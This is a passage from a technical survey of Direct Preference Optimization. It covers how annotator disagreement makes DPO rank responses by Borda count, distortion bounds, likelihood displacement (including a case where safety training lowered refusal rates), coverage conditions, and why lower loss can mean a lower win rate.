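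The effect can be much larger when a minority has strong objections. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, a bland response has a reward of 0.5 for everyone. A second response has a reward of 1 for 90% of people and −10 for the other 10%, who find it offensive. Its average reward is −0.1, yet people choose it over the bland one 56% of the time, and a few hundred comparisons are enough to establish that. With $\beta=0.1$, DPO multiplies the odds of the offensive response over the bland one by about 11.

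### Ranking by Borda count

If DPO does not rank responses by average reward, the next question is what it does rank them by. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell found the answer for reward models, and Shirali and colleagues restate it for DPO. With unlimited data, the implicit rewards put responses in order of their Borda count. This is the average rate at which a response is preferred to the other responses sampled with it:

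$$\text{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\big[P(y\succ y')\big],$$

where $D$ is the distribution that supplies responses for comparison. The name comes from a voting rule that gives each candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks below it.

The proof uses the condition for the minimum of the population loss, which is that each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. If $s(y)$ is the implicit reward of $y$, this means

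$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\big[\sigma(s(y)-s(y'))\big]=\text{Borda}(y).$$

The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $s(y)$ for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher implicit reward. This holds if both responses in a pair come independently from $D$ and the policy class can express any scores. It determines only the order of the rewards, and Shirali and colleagues know of no general formula for the size of the gaps between rewards.

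If all annotators share one reward, the Borda order is the same as the reward order whatever $D$ is. If they disagree, the Borda order can depend on $D$. Suppose there are two equally common types of annotator and three responses, X, Y and Z. Type A's rewards are 6, 1 and 4, and type B's are 3, 9 and 4. Y has the highest average reward, at 5, followed by X at 4.5 and Z at 4. People choose Y over X 50.2% of the time. But X beats Z 57% of the time, while Y beats Z only 52% of the time, so comparisons with Z raise X's Borda score more than Y's.

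If X and Y are equally common in the dataset, DPO ranks Y first when Z makes up 2% of the responses and X first when Z makes up 4%. The order changes even though nobody's opinion of X or Y has, and it would still change with unlimited data that covered every response well. The order also depends on how consistently people choose. When all three responses are equally common, DPO ranks X first, but halving every reward gap, which makes choices less consistent, would put Y first.

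The mix of comparisons in a dataset matters when a policy is too restricted to express the true reward, as an earlier section showed. When annotators disagree, the mix matters even for a policy that can express any reward. Adding responses from another model may therefore reverse DPO's ranking of two responses already in the dataset.

To see how often this could happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues analysed 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They grouped respondents by political leaning and inferred each group's rewards from how often it chose each answer. For 306 questions, or 20%, changing how answers were sampled could alter the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could alter the top answer. In half of the cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough. These are survey answers rather than chatbot responses, and the method ignores disagreement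 within each political group, so the figures are only a rough guide to preference datasets.

### Why anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the average

A better algorithm would not solve the problem if it used the same data. A second population in which everyone agrees that medium summaries are better than short or long ones by 0.013 would produce exactly the same preference rates as the three types of reader above. Medium summaries have the highest average reward in this second population but the lowest in the first. A method that uses only anonymous comparisons cannot distinguish the two populations, so it cannot rank the summaries correctly for both.

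Shirali and colleagues prove a general version. With at least two responses and two types of annotator, no algorithm can reliably do better than chance at ranking responses by average reward. In one proof, they multiply everyone's rewards by 100, then add enough indifferent people that the original ones make up only 1% of the total. The average rewards stay the same, but 99% of the labels are coin flips, and every pooled preference rate lies within half a percentage point of 50%. Repeating these steps makes the data as uninformative as one likes without changing the correct ranking, so no fixed sample size is enough for every population.

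The same ambiguity affects the size of a preference. If everyone prefers one response two-thirds of the time, the average reward gap is 0.69. If half of people prefer it 97% of the time and the other half 37%, the pooled rate is still two-thirds, but the average gap is 1.41.

### Labels that identify the annotator

The ambiguity arises because the dataset does not show which labels come from the same person. Recording this allows an approximate correction to DPO. Let $\bar\Delta$ be the average reward gap between two responses and $V$ the variance of that gap across people. The pooled preference rate is then approximately

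$$\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V.$$

Treating DPO's implicit reward as the average reward keeps only the first term. That term alone predicts that medium summaries beat short ones 41.7% of the time. Adding the second term raises the prediction to 48.9%, compared with a true rate of 50.3%.

Estimating $V$ requires two labels from the same person. Suppose 70% of the pooled labels favour one response. If everyone is equally unsure, a person who answers twice independently will choose that response both times with probability 0.49. If seven people in ten are certain of it and the other three are certain of the opposite, the probability is 0.70. Subtracting the square of the pooled rate from this probability gives the variance of people's choice probabilities, which is 0 in the first case and 0.21 in the second. Dividing the variance by $\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2$ gives an estimate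 of $V$. Shirali and colleagues avoid asking anyone the same question twice by training an auxiliary model on pairs of labels that the same person gave to different questions.

The conversion is crude when people disagree strongly. In the summary example, it gives a variance of 1.8, half the true value of 3.6. This may be one reason the correction worked better at twice its theoretical strength in a small synthetic experiment. That experiment had three types of user with different favourite responses. Ordinary DPO favoured a compromise between them, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward.

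A developer can optimise average reward exactly with richer data, in which one annotator of each type labels every pair. The developer keeps only the pairs on which all the annotators agree. Among these pairs, the odds that the annotators prefer one response to the other are the product of their individual odds, so the log odds are the sum of their reward gaps. With $m$ equally common types, this sum is $m$ times the average gap. A DPO loss that multiplies the implicit reward gap by $m$ on these pairs therefore converges to the policy that is best for average reward.

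When the three types compare medium and short summaries, they all agree only 9% of the time, but 73% of those unanimous verdicts favour short summaries, which have the higher average reward. With about 200 sets of three labels, one from each type, that majority would be two standard errors above 50%. So 600 labels from known types can be enough to support the right answer, even though 100,000 anonymous labels support the wrong one.

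However, the method discards most of its data. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that depends on a pair only through the trained and reference policies must ignore every pair on which the types disagree if it is to converge to the right policy. With ten types who are each evenly split, the method would keep only about one pair in 500. A developer can avoid discarding these pairs by training a separate reward model for each type, averaging their scores and using the averages to relabel the dataset before running DPO, but this means training and storing many models.

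Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimous-pairs method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of paired chatbot responses. They replaced the original labels with labels from three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Ordinary DPO ordered 67.4% of test pairs correctly by average reward, and the unanimous-pairs loss raised this to 71.7%. For explicit reward models, the figure rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. But they resampled the labels for each pair until all three types agreed, and the comparison doesn't count the labels they discarded.

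### How much average utility DPO can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how large the loss can get. They assume that each person's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio, given unlimited comparisons, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves, so a distortion of 1 is perfect.

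Their bounds depend on how sharply people choose. A person prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big(k\,(u(y)-u(y'))\big)$, where $u$ is that person's utility and a larger $k$ means more consistent choices. Gölz and colleagues call this constant β, but it has nothing to do with DPO's penalty, so here it is written $k$. The key quantity is

$$D_k=\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}.$$

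| Method | Distortion with no limit on distance from the reference policy | Distortion with such a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least $D_k$ | At least $D_k$ |
| Nash learning, which seeks a policy that no other policy beats on average | $D_k$ | $D_k$ |
| DPO and two-stage RLHF | At most $D_k^2$, and at least about $k$ when $k$ is large | Grows at least exponentially with $k$, and has no upper bound for some ways of pairing responses |

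If people choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, $k$ is about 4.6 and $D_k$ is 2.34. Nash learning then guarantees 43% of the best achievable average utility. DPO with no distance limit guarantees 18%, although its true worst case may be better.

The lower bound for all methods comes from a population in which a small minority values one response highly and gives the rest zero, while the majority gives that response zero and the rest a tiny utility. If the minority is the right size, comparisons of every pair split 50–50. Even unlimited comparisons then cannot show which response the minority values, though its average utility is $D_k$ times that of any other.

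DPO's exponential bound has a different cause, as an example with $k=4.6$ shows. Suppose 96% of people give A a utility of 0.22, B zero and C 1, while the other 4% give B a utility of 1 and both A and C zero. The average utility is 0.21 for A and 0.04 for B, and people choose A over B 70% of the time. But they choose B over C 4.9% of the time, and A over C only 4.6% of the time. If almost every comparison in the dataset involves C, DPO gives B a higher score than A. Now suppose the reference policy almost never writes C, and the limit on distance from it is too tight for the trained policy to make C common but loose enough for it to choose freely between A and B. The trained policy will then choose B nearly every time and get about a fifth of the utility it could have had.

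This construction requires a dataset whose responses differ greatly from the reference policy's. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad DPO can be when the responses are sampled from the reference policy, as in the original DPO procedure. The unbounded case requires pairs whose two responses are not drawn independently from the same distribution. Many real datasets pair responses this way, but the theorem shows only that some pairing rules are disastrous.

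A developer who knows something about each user can do better by giving different groups different policies. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, describe an algorithm that achieves a distortion of at most about $D_k$ in each of a chosen set of groups simultaneously, even if the groups overlap. It needs only one comparison from each person and a record of that person's groups. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee better than $D_k$ at any sample size if group membership is unrelated to preferences. If almost all of a group's members share a favourite response, and the policy is free to choose it, the distortion for that group approaches 1.

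Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. The distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without group information. Both figures are far below the worst-case bounds, which suggests that ordinary disagreement may cause much less distortion than the theory allows.

### Richer models and larger panels

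Training a more capable model on the same comparisons does not remove the disagreement, and can make it more visible. Suppose annotators agree about accuracy but not about length or tone. A model whose features capture only accuracy gives equally accurate responses the same score, so conflicts over length and tone look like noise. A model whose features also capture length and tone can score those responses differently, but it must then fit a single set of scores to all the comparisons between them, including any cycles.

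Dong and colleagues use this reasoning to prove the trade-off described earlier between embedding loss (from responses the features merge) and agreement cost (from conflicts between those they separate). If each additional feature only adds distinctions, the features predict the pooled preference rates at least as accurately as before. A strong cycle in those rates can stay hidden only if merging similar responses shifts at least one of its three rates substantially, so more of the cycles must appear as this error shrinks. A lower bound on the agreement cost therefore rises steadily, although the cost itself may sometimes fall.

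Dong and colleagues ran experiments on real preferences, using the joke ratings in Jester, the sushi rankings in Sushi and the judgements of chatbot answers in MT-Bench. A single person's ratings or rankings cannot form a cycle, so any cycles in the first two datasets come from pooling. They used pretrained language encoders to turn each item into a list of numbers, and varied how many of those numbers the scores could use. When the scores could use more of them, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose on all three datasets, for both explicit reward models and DPO. Some of the apparent limit of a small model is disagreement between people, which a larger model cannot remove.

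More annotators do remove some cycles. Liu and colleagues' earlier result, that majority cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows, assumes that at least three labellers independently draw rankings with no ties or inconsistencies. These rankings are either uniformly random or drawn from a Luce model, which fills each place by choosing among the remaining responses with probabilities proportional to fixed weights that must stay within set limits. For three responses, Liu and colleagues found by simulation that about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce a cycle.

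Under the Luce model, a random person ranks response $i$ above response $j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, where the $\lambda$s are the weights. This is a Bradley-Terry model, so the population has no triangle-curl. The cycles in the theorem come from the small panel of labellers, whose majorities differ by chance from those of the population. As the developer recruits more people, the pooled rates approach ones that a single score can represent, but the cycles remain if the same few people just label more pairs. In Condorcet's example, the cycle exists in the whole population, so recruiting more people doesn't remove it.

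### Whether average reward is the right standard

Much of this criticism of DPO assumes that a model should maximise average reward. Shirali and colleagues give a technical reason for that choice. Comparisons reveal each person's rewards only up to an added constant, so the ranking of responses should not change if someone's rewards all rise by the same amount. Under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards guarantees this, and equal weights are the natural default. They also say that how to combine people's interests is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people.

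In the Bradley-Terry model, the size of a person's reward gap is determined by how consistently that person chooses. Averaging these gaps across people therefore gives a careful annotator more influence than a hasty one with the same opinions, and it is debatable whether consistency measures how much someone cares.

The Borda count avoids this by giving every vote the same weight. It favours the response that a random person is most likely to prefer to a random alternative, which is a reasonable aim for a model that must give everyone the same answer. Some voting theorists, notably the mathematician Donald Saari, have long defended it, and Azar and colleagues deliberately chose it as the objective for identity preference optimisation. By this standard, preferring medium summaries in the summary example may be a sensible compromise, because they have some value for every type of reader, while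 short ones are worth nothing to two of the three types.

Disagreement may also be rare on many tasks, such as mathematics problems with a single correct answer. In the Pew surveys, Borda count and average reward gave the same ranking for most questions. Shirali and colleagues think this may be because the political groups often answered alike. When one AI judge supplies all the labels, annotators can't disagree, but the dataset then records the judge's preferences rather than those of the model's users.

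The dependence on sampling remains a problem even for someone who prefers the Borda count, because a Borda count is defined only relative to a set of alternatives. In an election, the alternatives are the candidates, but in a DPO dataset they are whatever responses the developer happened to collect. Before more data can bring DPO closer to the right Borda ranking, the developer has to decide which alternatives should count and how often each should appear.

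## What a good fit to the comparisons leaves undetermined

The DPO loss depends on the trained policy only through the gaps between the implicit rewards of compared responses. Suppose the reference policy produces response A 45% of the time, B 45% and C 10%. People prefer A to B 70% of the time, and the dataset never includes C. With $\beta=1$, a policy that produces A 63%, B 27% and C 10% of the time predicts this preference exactly. So does one that produces A 7%, B 3% and C 90% of the time. Both have the lowest possible loss, however many comparisons of A and B the dataset contains and however bad C is.

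Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove the general rule in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. If a policy minimises the population loss, so does any policy made by scaling its probabilities for all the compared responses to a prompt by the same factor and dividing the remaining probability among the other responses in any way. Which of these policies training reaches depends on where it starts and on how the model's shared weights link one response to another.

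### How a preferred response loses probability

When training lowers the probability of a chosen response, that probability must shift to other responses. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls even as the loss decreases. They call the displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when those responses are much worse.

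A language model summarises the text so far as a vector of numbers, the hidden embedding $h$, and stores another vector $W_z$ for each token $z$. The larger the inner product of $h$ and $W_z$, the more likely $z$ is to come next. When both responses are single tokens, the DPO gradient moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$. Each token's log-probability then changes in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\;W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle,$$

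apart from a term that is the same for every token. If the chosen and rejected tokens have similar vectors, the small difference between them may point towards some third token.

For example, suppose one direction in this space runs from denial to agreement, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and the more emphatic "Never" at −2. Suppose also that "No" and "Never" differ only in this direction. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" then moves $h$ towards agreement, because "No" is the milder denial. The table shows what happens when training adjusts only $h$, with $\beta=0.1$.

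| Movement of $h$ | Yes | No | Never | Loss on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 85% | 10% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 76% | 24% | 0.4% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.001% | 0.51 |

"No" becomes more and more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but nearly all the probability goes to "Yes". More labels comparing "No" with "Never" do not help. If 70% of labellers prefer "No", the population loss is lowest when $h$ has moved by about 8.5, and the probability of "No" is then below one in a million. Comparisons of "No" with "Yes" would move $h$ back, because the loss would then depend on "Yes" too.

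Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They had each model answer in one token whether it agreed with a statement. After supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they trained the model with DPO on a single prompt. The preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every run. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was benign because other spellings of "yes" gained the most. Earlier work had attributed the drop to interference between training examples, responses of several tokens or the initial fine-tuning, but none of these was necessary.

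For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the hidden embeddings. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the embeddings over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

$$\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2.$$

When models were trained on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, the chosen responses lost more probability in higher-scoring groups and gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict these changes.

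### When more pairs make displacement worse

The most serious example concerns safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of a set of unsafe prompts and labelled refusals as better than answers. The model already refused often, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. DPO training on these pairs cut the model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though the labels rewarded only refusal. Gemma-2B-IT's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

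Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the fall. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more brought the problem back, so in this case a small part of the dataset worked better than the whole. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses also prevented the fall, but refusal rates rose less than with filtering.

Displacement can occur with any number of pairs, and Razin and colleagues show that adding pairs can worsen it even when the new pairs do not contradict the existing ones. Kim and colleagues observed that one gradient step on a single pair made the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable, but one step on a large batch made many chosen responses less probable. They attribute this to similarities in meaning between responses to different prompts.

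Research in 2026 has mostly tried to change the training method rather than the data. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to the implicit reward not being normalised, finds the effect concentrated on a few outlier tokens, and adds a penalty that corrects them. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the push against rejected responses. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) seeks a different measure of distance from the reference policy.

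*ACPO* (2026) reports that when a model that handles images and text was trained with DPO, the average implicit reward of chosen responses rose briefly and then fell to about +2, while that of rejected responses fell to −25. With a loss that treats the two responses differently, the averages were about +10 and −20. A positive implicit reward means that a response is more likely than under the reference policy. So although DPO lost most of an early gain in this experiment, the chosen responses were still more likely, on average, than at the start.

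Whether to discard similar pairs is disputed. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) argues for keeping difficult pairs and training on them differently. In tests with Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback, its method beat two losses designed to stop chosen responses from becoming less likely. The two findings are compatible, because displacement may often be benign in UltraFeedback, which covers general requests that have many good answers. Displacement is less likely to be benign in mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that few responses to mathematics and reasoning problems are correct, and that several studies found models did worse on them after DPO.

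Displacement can even be desirable. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes three responses whose features lie on a line, with the second halfway between the first and the third. Suppose their rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, and the dataset compares only the first two. (The published example lists the reward weights in the opposite order, which would make the third response the worst.) If a policy's log-probabilities are linear in the features, fitting the reward gap of 4.5 between the first two responses implies the same gap between the second and third. With $\beta=1$ and equal starting probabilities, the chosen second response falls from 33% to about 1%, while the third, which is the best but was never compared, ends up with 98.9% of the probability.

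Song and colleagues also simulated 100 responses with 16 features each and trained a model on 10,000 comparisons among 50 of them. The chosen responses lost probability, while the best response, which was not among the 50, gained it. In a second simulation, with 500 responses that shared no features, DPO raised the average probability of the responses missing from the data, regardless of their quality. Displacement is therefore useful when the model generalises correctly from the compared responses to the others.

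The most useful pairs to add to the preference data are those whose responses clearly differ in the quality that matters, such as a refusal and a harmful answer, and those that include whichever response is gaining probability. Adding more pairs of near-identical responses can make the model worse, even if the labels are accurate and the model wrote the responses.

### Responses missing from the dataset

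The general question is how well the compared responses include those that the trained policy would itself produce, which is called coverage. Song and colleagues analyse it for datasets whose responses come from the reference policy and whose labels follow a Bradley-Terry model. Their strongest condition, global coverage, requires a constant $C$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

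for every policy $\pi$, prompt $x$ and response $y$. They prove that DPO needs this condition to guarantee a good policy, and that the condition is also sufficient when the implicit reward is accurate on the data.

The proof that it is necessary uses three responses, of which the reference policy produces only the first two. Suppose those two both have a true reward of 0, and the reference policy produces each half the time. The best policy does the same. Now take $\beta=0.1$ and a trained policy that gives both responses an implicit reward of −0.01. The gap between the two rewards is zero, as it should be, so the loss is as low as possible, and each reward is wrong by only 0.01. But an implicit reward of −0.01 multiplies a response's probability by $e^{-0.1}$, or 0.905. The trained policy therefore produces the first two responses 45.2% of the time each and the third 9.5% of the time. Because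 the reference policy never produces the third response, the KL penalty is infinite.

The example favours DPO by assuming that the implicit rewards are nearly right in absolute terms. The loss depends only on the difference between them, so the third response could have any probability without changing the loss.

A real language model gives every response some probability, so the KL penalty is finite, but $C$ can still be very large. Song and colleagues bound DPO's shortfall in value by a constant times $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on the data. If $\varepsilon$ falls in proportion to $1/n$, quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. If the reference policy gives a response a probability of $10^{-30}$, $C$ may be as large as $10^{30}$, and no feasible number of comparisons makes the bound useful.

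More pairs from the same source also rarely contain what earlier pairs lacked. If the source produces a certain response once in a billion attempts, a million pairs have about a 0.2% chance of including it. Additional pairs mainly make the estimated gaps between common responses more precise.

Two-stage RLHF needs a weaker coverage condition than DPO. It draws samples from the policy during training and measures the KL penalty on them, which discourages the policy from drifting towards responses that the reference policy rarely produces. If the developer clips the learned rewards to lie between $-R$ and $R$, the best policy's KL divergence from the reference policy cannot exceed $2R/\beta$, which is 20 for $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. The reference policy then has to cover only policies within that limit. Song and colleagues point out, however, that some responses can still become exponentially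 more likely within it.

Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) addresses DPO's lack of control over the KL divergence from the reference policy. It keeps the DPO loss on the original comparisons and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh samples from the current policy, which need no labels. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO won 44.4% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, and HyPO raised this to 50.5%. The KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. HyPO still won less often than two-stage RLHF did in earlier work, so the lack of control over KL divergence probably explains only part of the difference between DPO and RLHF.

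### Pairs from the current policy

Labelled samples from the current policy limit its movement and also bring its mistakes into the training data. In the three-response example, the trained policy produces the third response 9.5% of the time. If the developer draws both responses in each new pair from this policy, about 17% of pairs will compare the third response with one of the others. Once a judge labels these pairs, the loss depends on the third response's implicit reward. Pairs from the original reference policy would never include that response. The more often the model makes a mistake, the more often new pairs will include it, which is the main reason to collect pairs from the current policy.

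Kim and colleagues recommend such training in rounds, with the current model as the new reference policy each time. By their own argument, however, a policy cannot supply good responses that it practically never writes, so a developer may also need responses from a stronger model or a person. Fresh pairs also do not fix a policy class that cannot express the right reward, as an earlier section explained. In the refusal experiment, the initial model wrote both responses in every pair, but the two were too alike to be useful.

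Adding good responses seems to matter more than adding bad ones. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied the quality of the chosen and rejected responses separately. Improving the chosen responses consistently improved the trained model, whereas changing the quality of the rejected ones had little effect. When they kept the quality gap within pairs constant, pairs of better responses still gave better results.

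Their explanation starts from a formula for the policy that minimises the population loss when the chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If $\beta=1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{DPO}}$ equals $\pi_w$, so DPO does no better than imitating the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses fundamentally limits DPO.

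That conclusion is too strong for smaller values of $\beta$. Suppose 60% of the chosen responses are good and 40% mediocre, while 30% of the rejected ones are good and 70% mediocre. With $\beta=0.1$, DPO multiplies the odds of a good response over a mediocre one by $3.5^{10}$, or about 276,000. The trained policy will almost always give a good response, so it can do better than the average chosen response. But the comparisons provide no direct evidence for any response better than the best one in the dataset.

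Pan et al. and Kim et al. both prove that a gradient step does not change the probability of a response that is missing from the dataset. Taken literally, this conflicts with likelihood displacement. The proofs assume that training can change each response's probability separately, but a language model uses the same weights for all responses. In Kim et al.'s experiment, a response that was not in the data but was similar in meaning to the chosen one gained probability. For real models, it is safer to conclude that training does change the probabilities of missing responses, with no label to correct those changes.

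### How well the implicit reward generalises

Training also changes the probabilities of responses missing from the comparisons, and therefore their implicit rewards. After the first movement in the example with "No" and "Never", the implicit rewards are about −0.13 for "No" and −0.33 for "Never", which is the right order. But "Yes" has an implicit reward of 0.27, which ranks it above "No", though no labeller has said it is better.

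A separate reward model could make the same mistake. If it scored tokens with the same vectors, training it to rank "No" above "Never" would also raise its score for "Yes". Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether separate reward models generalise better. Song and colleagues suggest that better generalisation by the reward model may be why HyPO did not match two-stage RLHF, but they did not test this.

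Their suggestion fits two experiments from earlier sections. Separate reward models did better than DPO in both Shi and colleagues' small-sample comparison and Shirali and colleagues' test with simulated annotators. But both experiments used test pairs similar to the training pairs, so they do not show how the methods compare on new kinds of response. Differences in output layers or training settings may also explain part of the gap.

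Comparisons covering new topics and new kinds of response would help with this problem, especially if they include cases where the true preference goes against a superficial cue. More pairs of the familiar kind can improve accuracy on familiar responses without showing whether the model has learned the right rule.

### Rejected responses that remain more likely

DPO can also fit every comparison perfectly and still leave the trained model more likely to write the rejected response than the chosen one. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$, the policy that minimises the population loss satisfies

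$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\alpha=0.7$ and $\beta=0.1$, training multiplies the odds of the chosen response by about 4,800. If the reference policy favours the rejected response by a million to one, the trained policy still favours it by about 200 to one. More labels would make the estimate of $\alpha$ more accurate but would not change the reference policy's odds.

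Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, used this formula to calculate how accurately a perfectly optimised model would rank responses. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher probability. They took $\alpha$ for each pair from AlpacaFarm, a public set of comparisons with four people's votes on each. They treated unanimous votes as a preference rate of 99.9%, because a rate of 100% would make the formula infinite. They did not know $\beta$ for every model, so they tried five values between 0.01 and 10 and reported the median result.

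They compared these ideals with the accuracy of four models released in 2023 and early 2024. The first two models in the table had DPO training. The length-adjusted figures use each response's log-probability divided by its number of tokens.

| Model | Accuracy | Median ideal | Length-adjusted accuracy | Length-adjusted median ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
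| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The gaps range from 19 to 59 percentage points, but they probably overstate how badly training failed. If the true preference rate is 80%, four people will all choose the more popular response 41% of the time. Treating that unanimous vote as a 99.9% preference rate makes the log-odds about five times too large, which makes the ideal accuracy too high. The ideal accuracy also assumes perfect training on the AlpacaFarm comparisons, which the four models had probably never seen.

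A second experiment avoids both problems. Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO and checked how it ranked the training pairs themselves. When validation loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mainly because the model became more confident about pairs it already ranked correctly.

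Chen and colleagues explain this with a threshold on the loss. If the reference policy favours the rejected response by a log-ratio of $c$, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only if its loss on that pair is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. With $\beta=0.1$, the threshold is 0.31 for $c=10$ but only 0.007 for $c=50$.

Differences in length often produce large values of $c$. In one of Chen and colleagues' hardest examples, the chosen response was a long paragraph of advice about private networks, the rejected one was "You're welcome", and $c$ was about 458. Even a model that usually gives detailed advice is far less likely to produce any particular paragraph than a stock phrase. Failing to reverse such a ranking is therefore weak evidence that a model is bad, and Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

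Later work has moved away from ranking accuracy. A 2026 measure by Wills and colleagues, for instance, can count a pair as correct even if the rejected response remains more probable. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, object instead that ranking accuracy gives every pair in the dataset equal weight, even if the model would almost never write either response.

When a wrong ranking does matter, a better reference policy helps more than extra labels. Training in rounds can also help. If the developer makes the trained model the new reference policy and trains on the same preference again, the total multiplier becomes about 23 million. In the million-to-one example, the policy would then favour the chosen response by about 23 to one. But this has the same effect on the pair as halving $\beta$, so it also lets the model move further from where it started. Using fresh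 pairs in the second round would help the developer check whether that movement did any harm.

### Why a lower loss can mean a lower win rate

Developers usually judge a trained model by its win rate, the probability that people or an AI judge prefer its response to a fixed opponent's. Zhang and Ranganath argue that preference data alone justify no other kind of evaluation. They require a measure to rise with the rate at which people prefer the model's response, and to weight each prompt and response by how often it occurs. They prove that only win rate and close variants, which apply an increasing function to each preference rate before averaging, meet both requirements. Average reward is one of these variants if preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model.

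DPO's loss and win rate do not always improve together. One reason is that an offline dataset does not weight responses by how often the current policy generates them, so the loss can fall while the policy shifts towards poor responses that are not in the dataset. Fresh pairs sampled from the current policy correct the weighting, but Zhang and Ranganath show that the loss and win rate can still fail to improve together.

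In Zhang and Ranganath's example, people prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% and A to C 93%. Each comparison pairs a response from the model in training with one from the starting model, and the preference rates are known exactly. The table gives the loss for $\beta=1$. Models 1 and 2 are theirs, and Model 3 is a further case with the same preferences.

| | A | B | C | DPO loss | Win rate over starting model | KL divergence from starting model |
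|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.69 | 50.0% | 0 |
| Model 1 | 60% | 7% | 33% | 0.59 | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Model 2 | 56% | 43% | 1% | 0.64 | 70.8% | 0.86 |
| Model 3 | 80% | 1% | 19% | 0.63 | 78.0% | 1.48 |

Model 1 has the lowest loss of the four, but Model 2 wins more often and is closer to the starting model. Model 2 wins more often because it almost never gives the worst response, C. This also makes its implicit rewards predict that B will beat C 97% of the time instead of 60%, which raises its loss. The mismatch between loss and win rate is larger for Model 3, which has a higher loss than Model 1 but wins far more often.

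This is consistent with the derivation of DPO. With enough data, full coverage and an expressive enough policy, $\pi^*$, the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty, still has the lowest loss. The mismatch matters because training normally stops before reaching $\pi^*$. Chen and colleagues saw a related pattern in a real DPO run. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but as the model moved further from the reference policy, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell, even though test loss was still improving.

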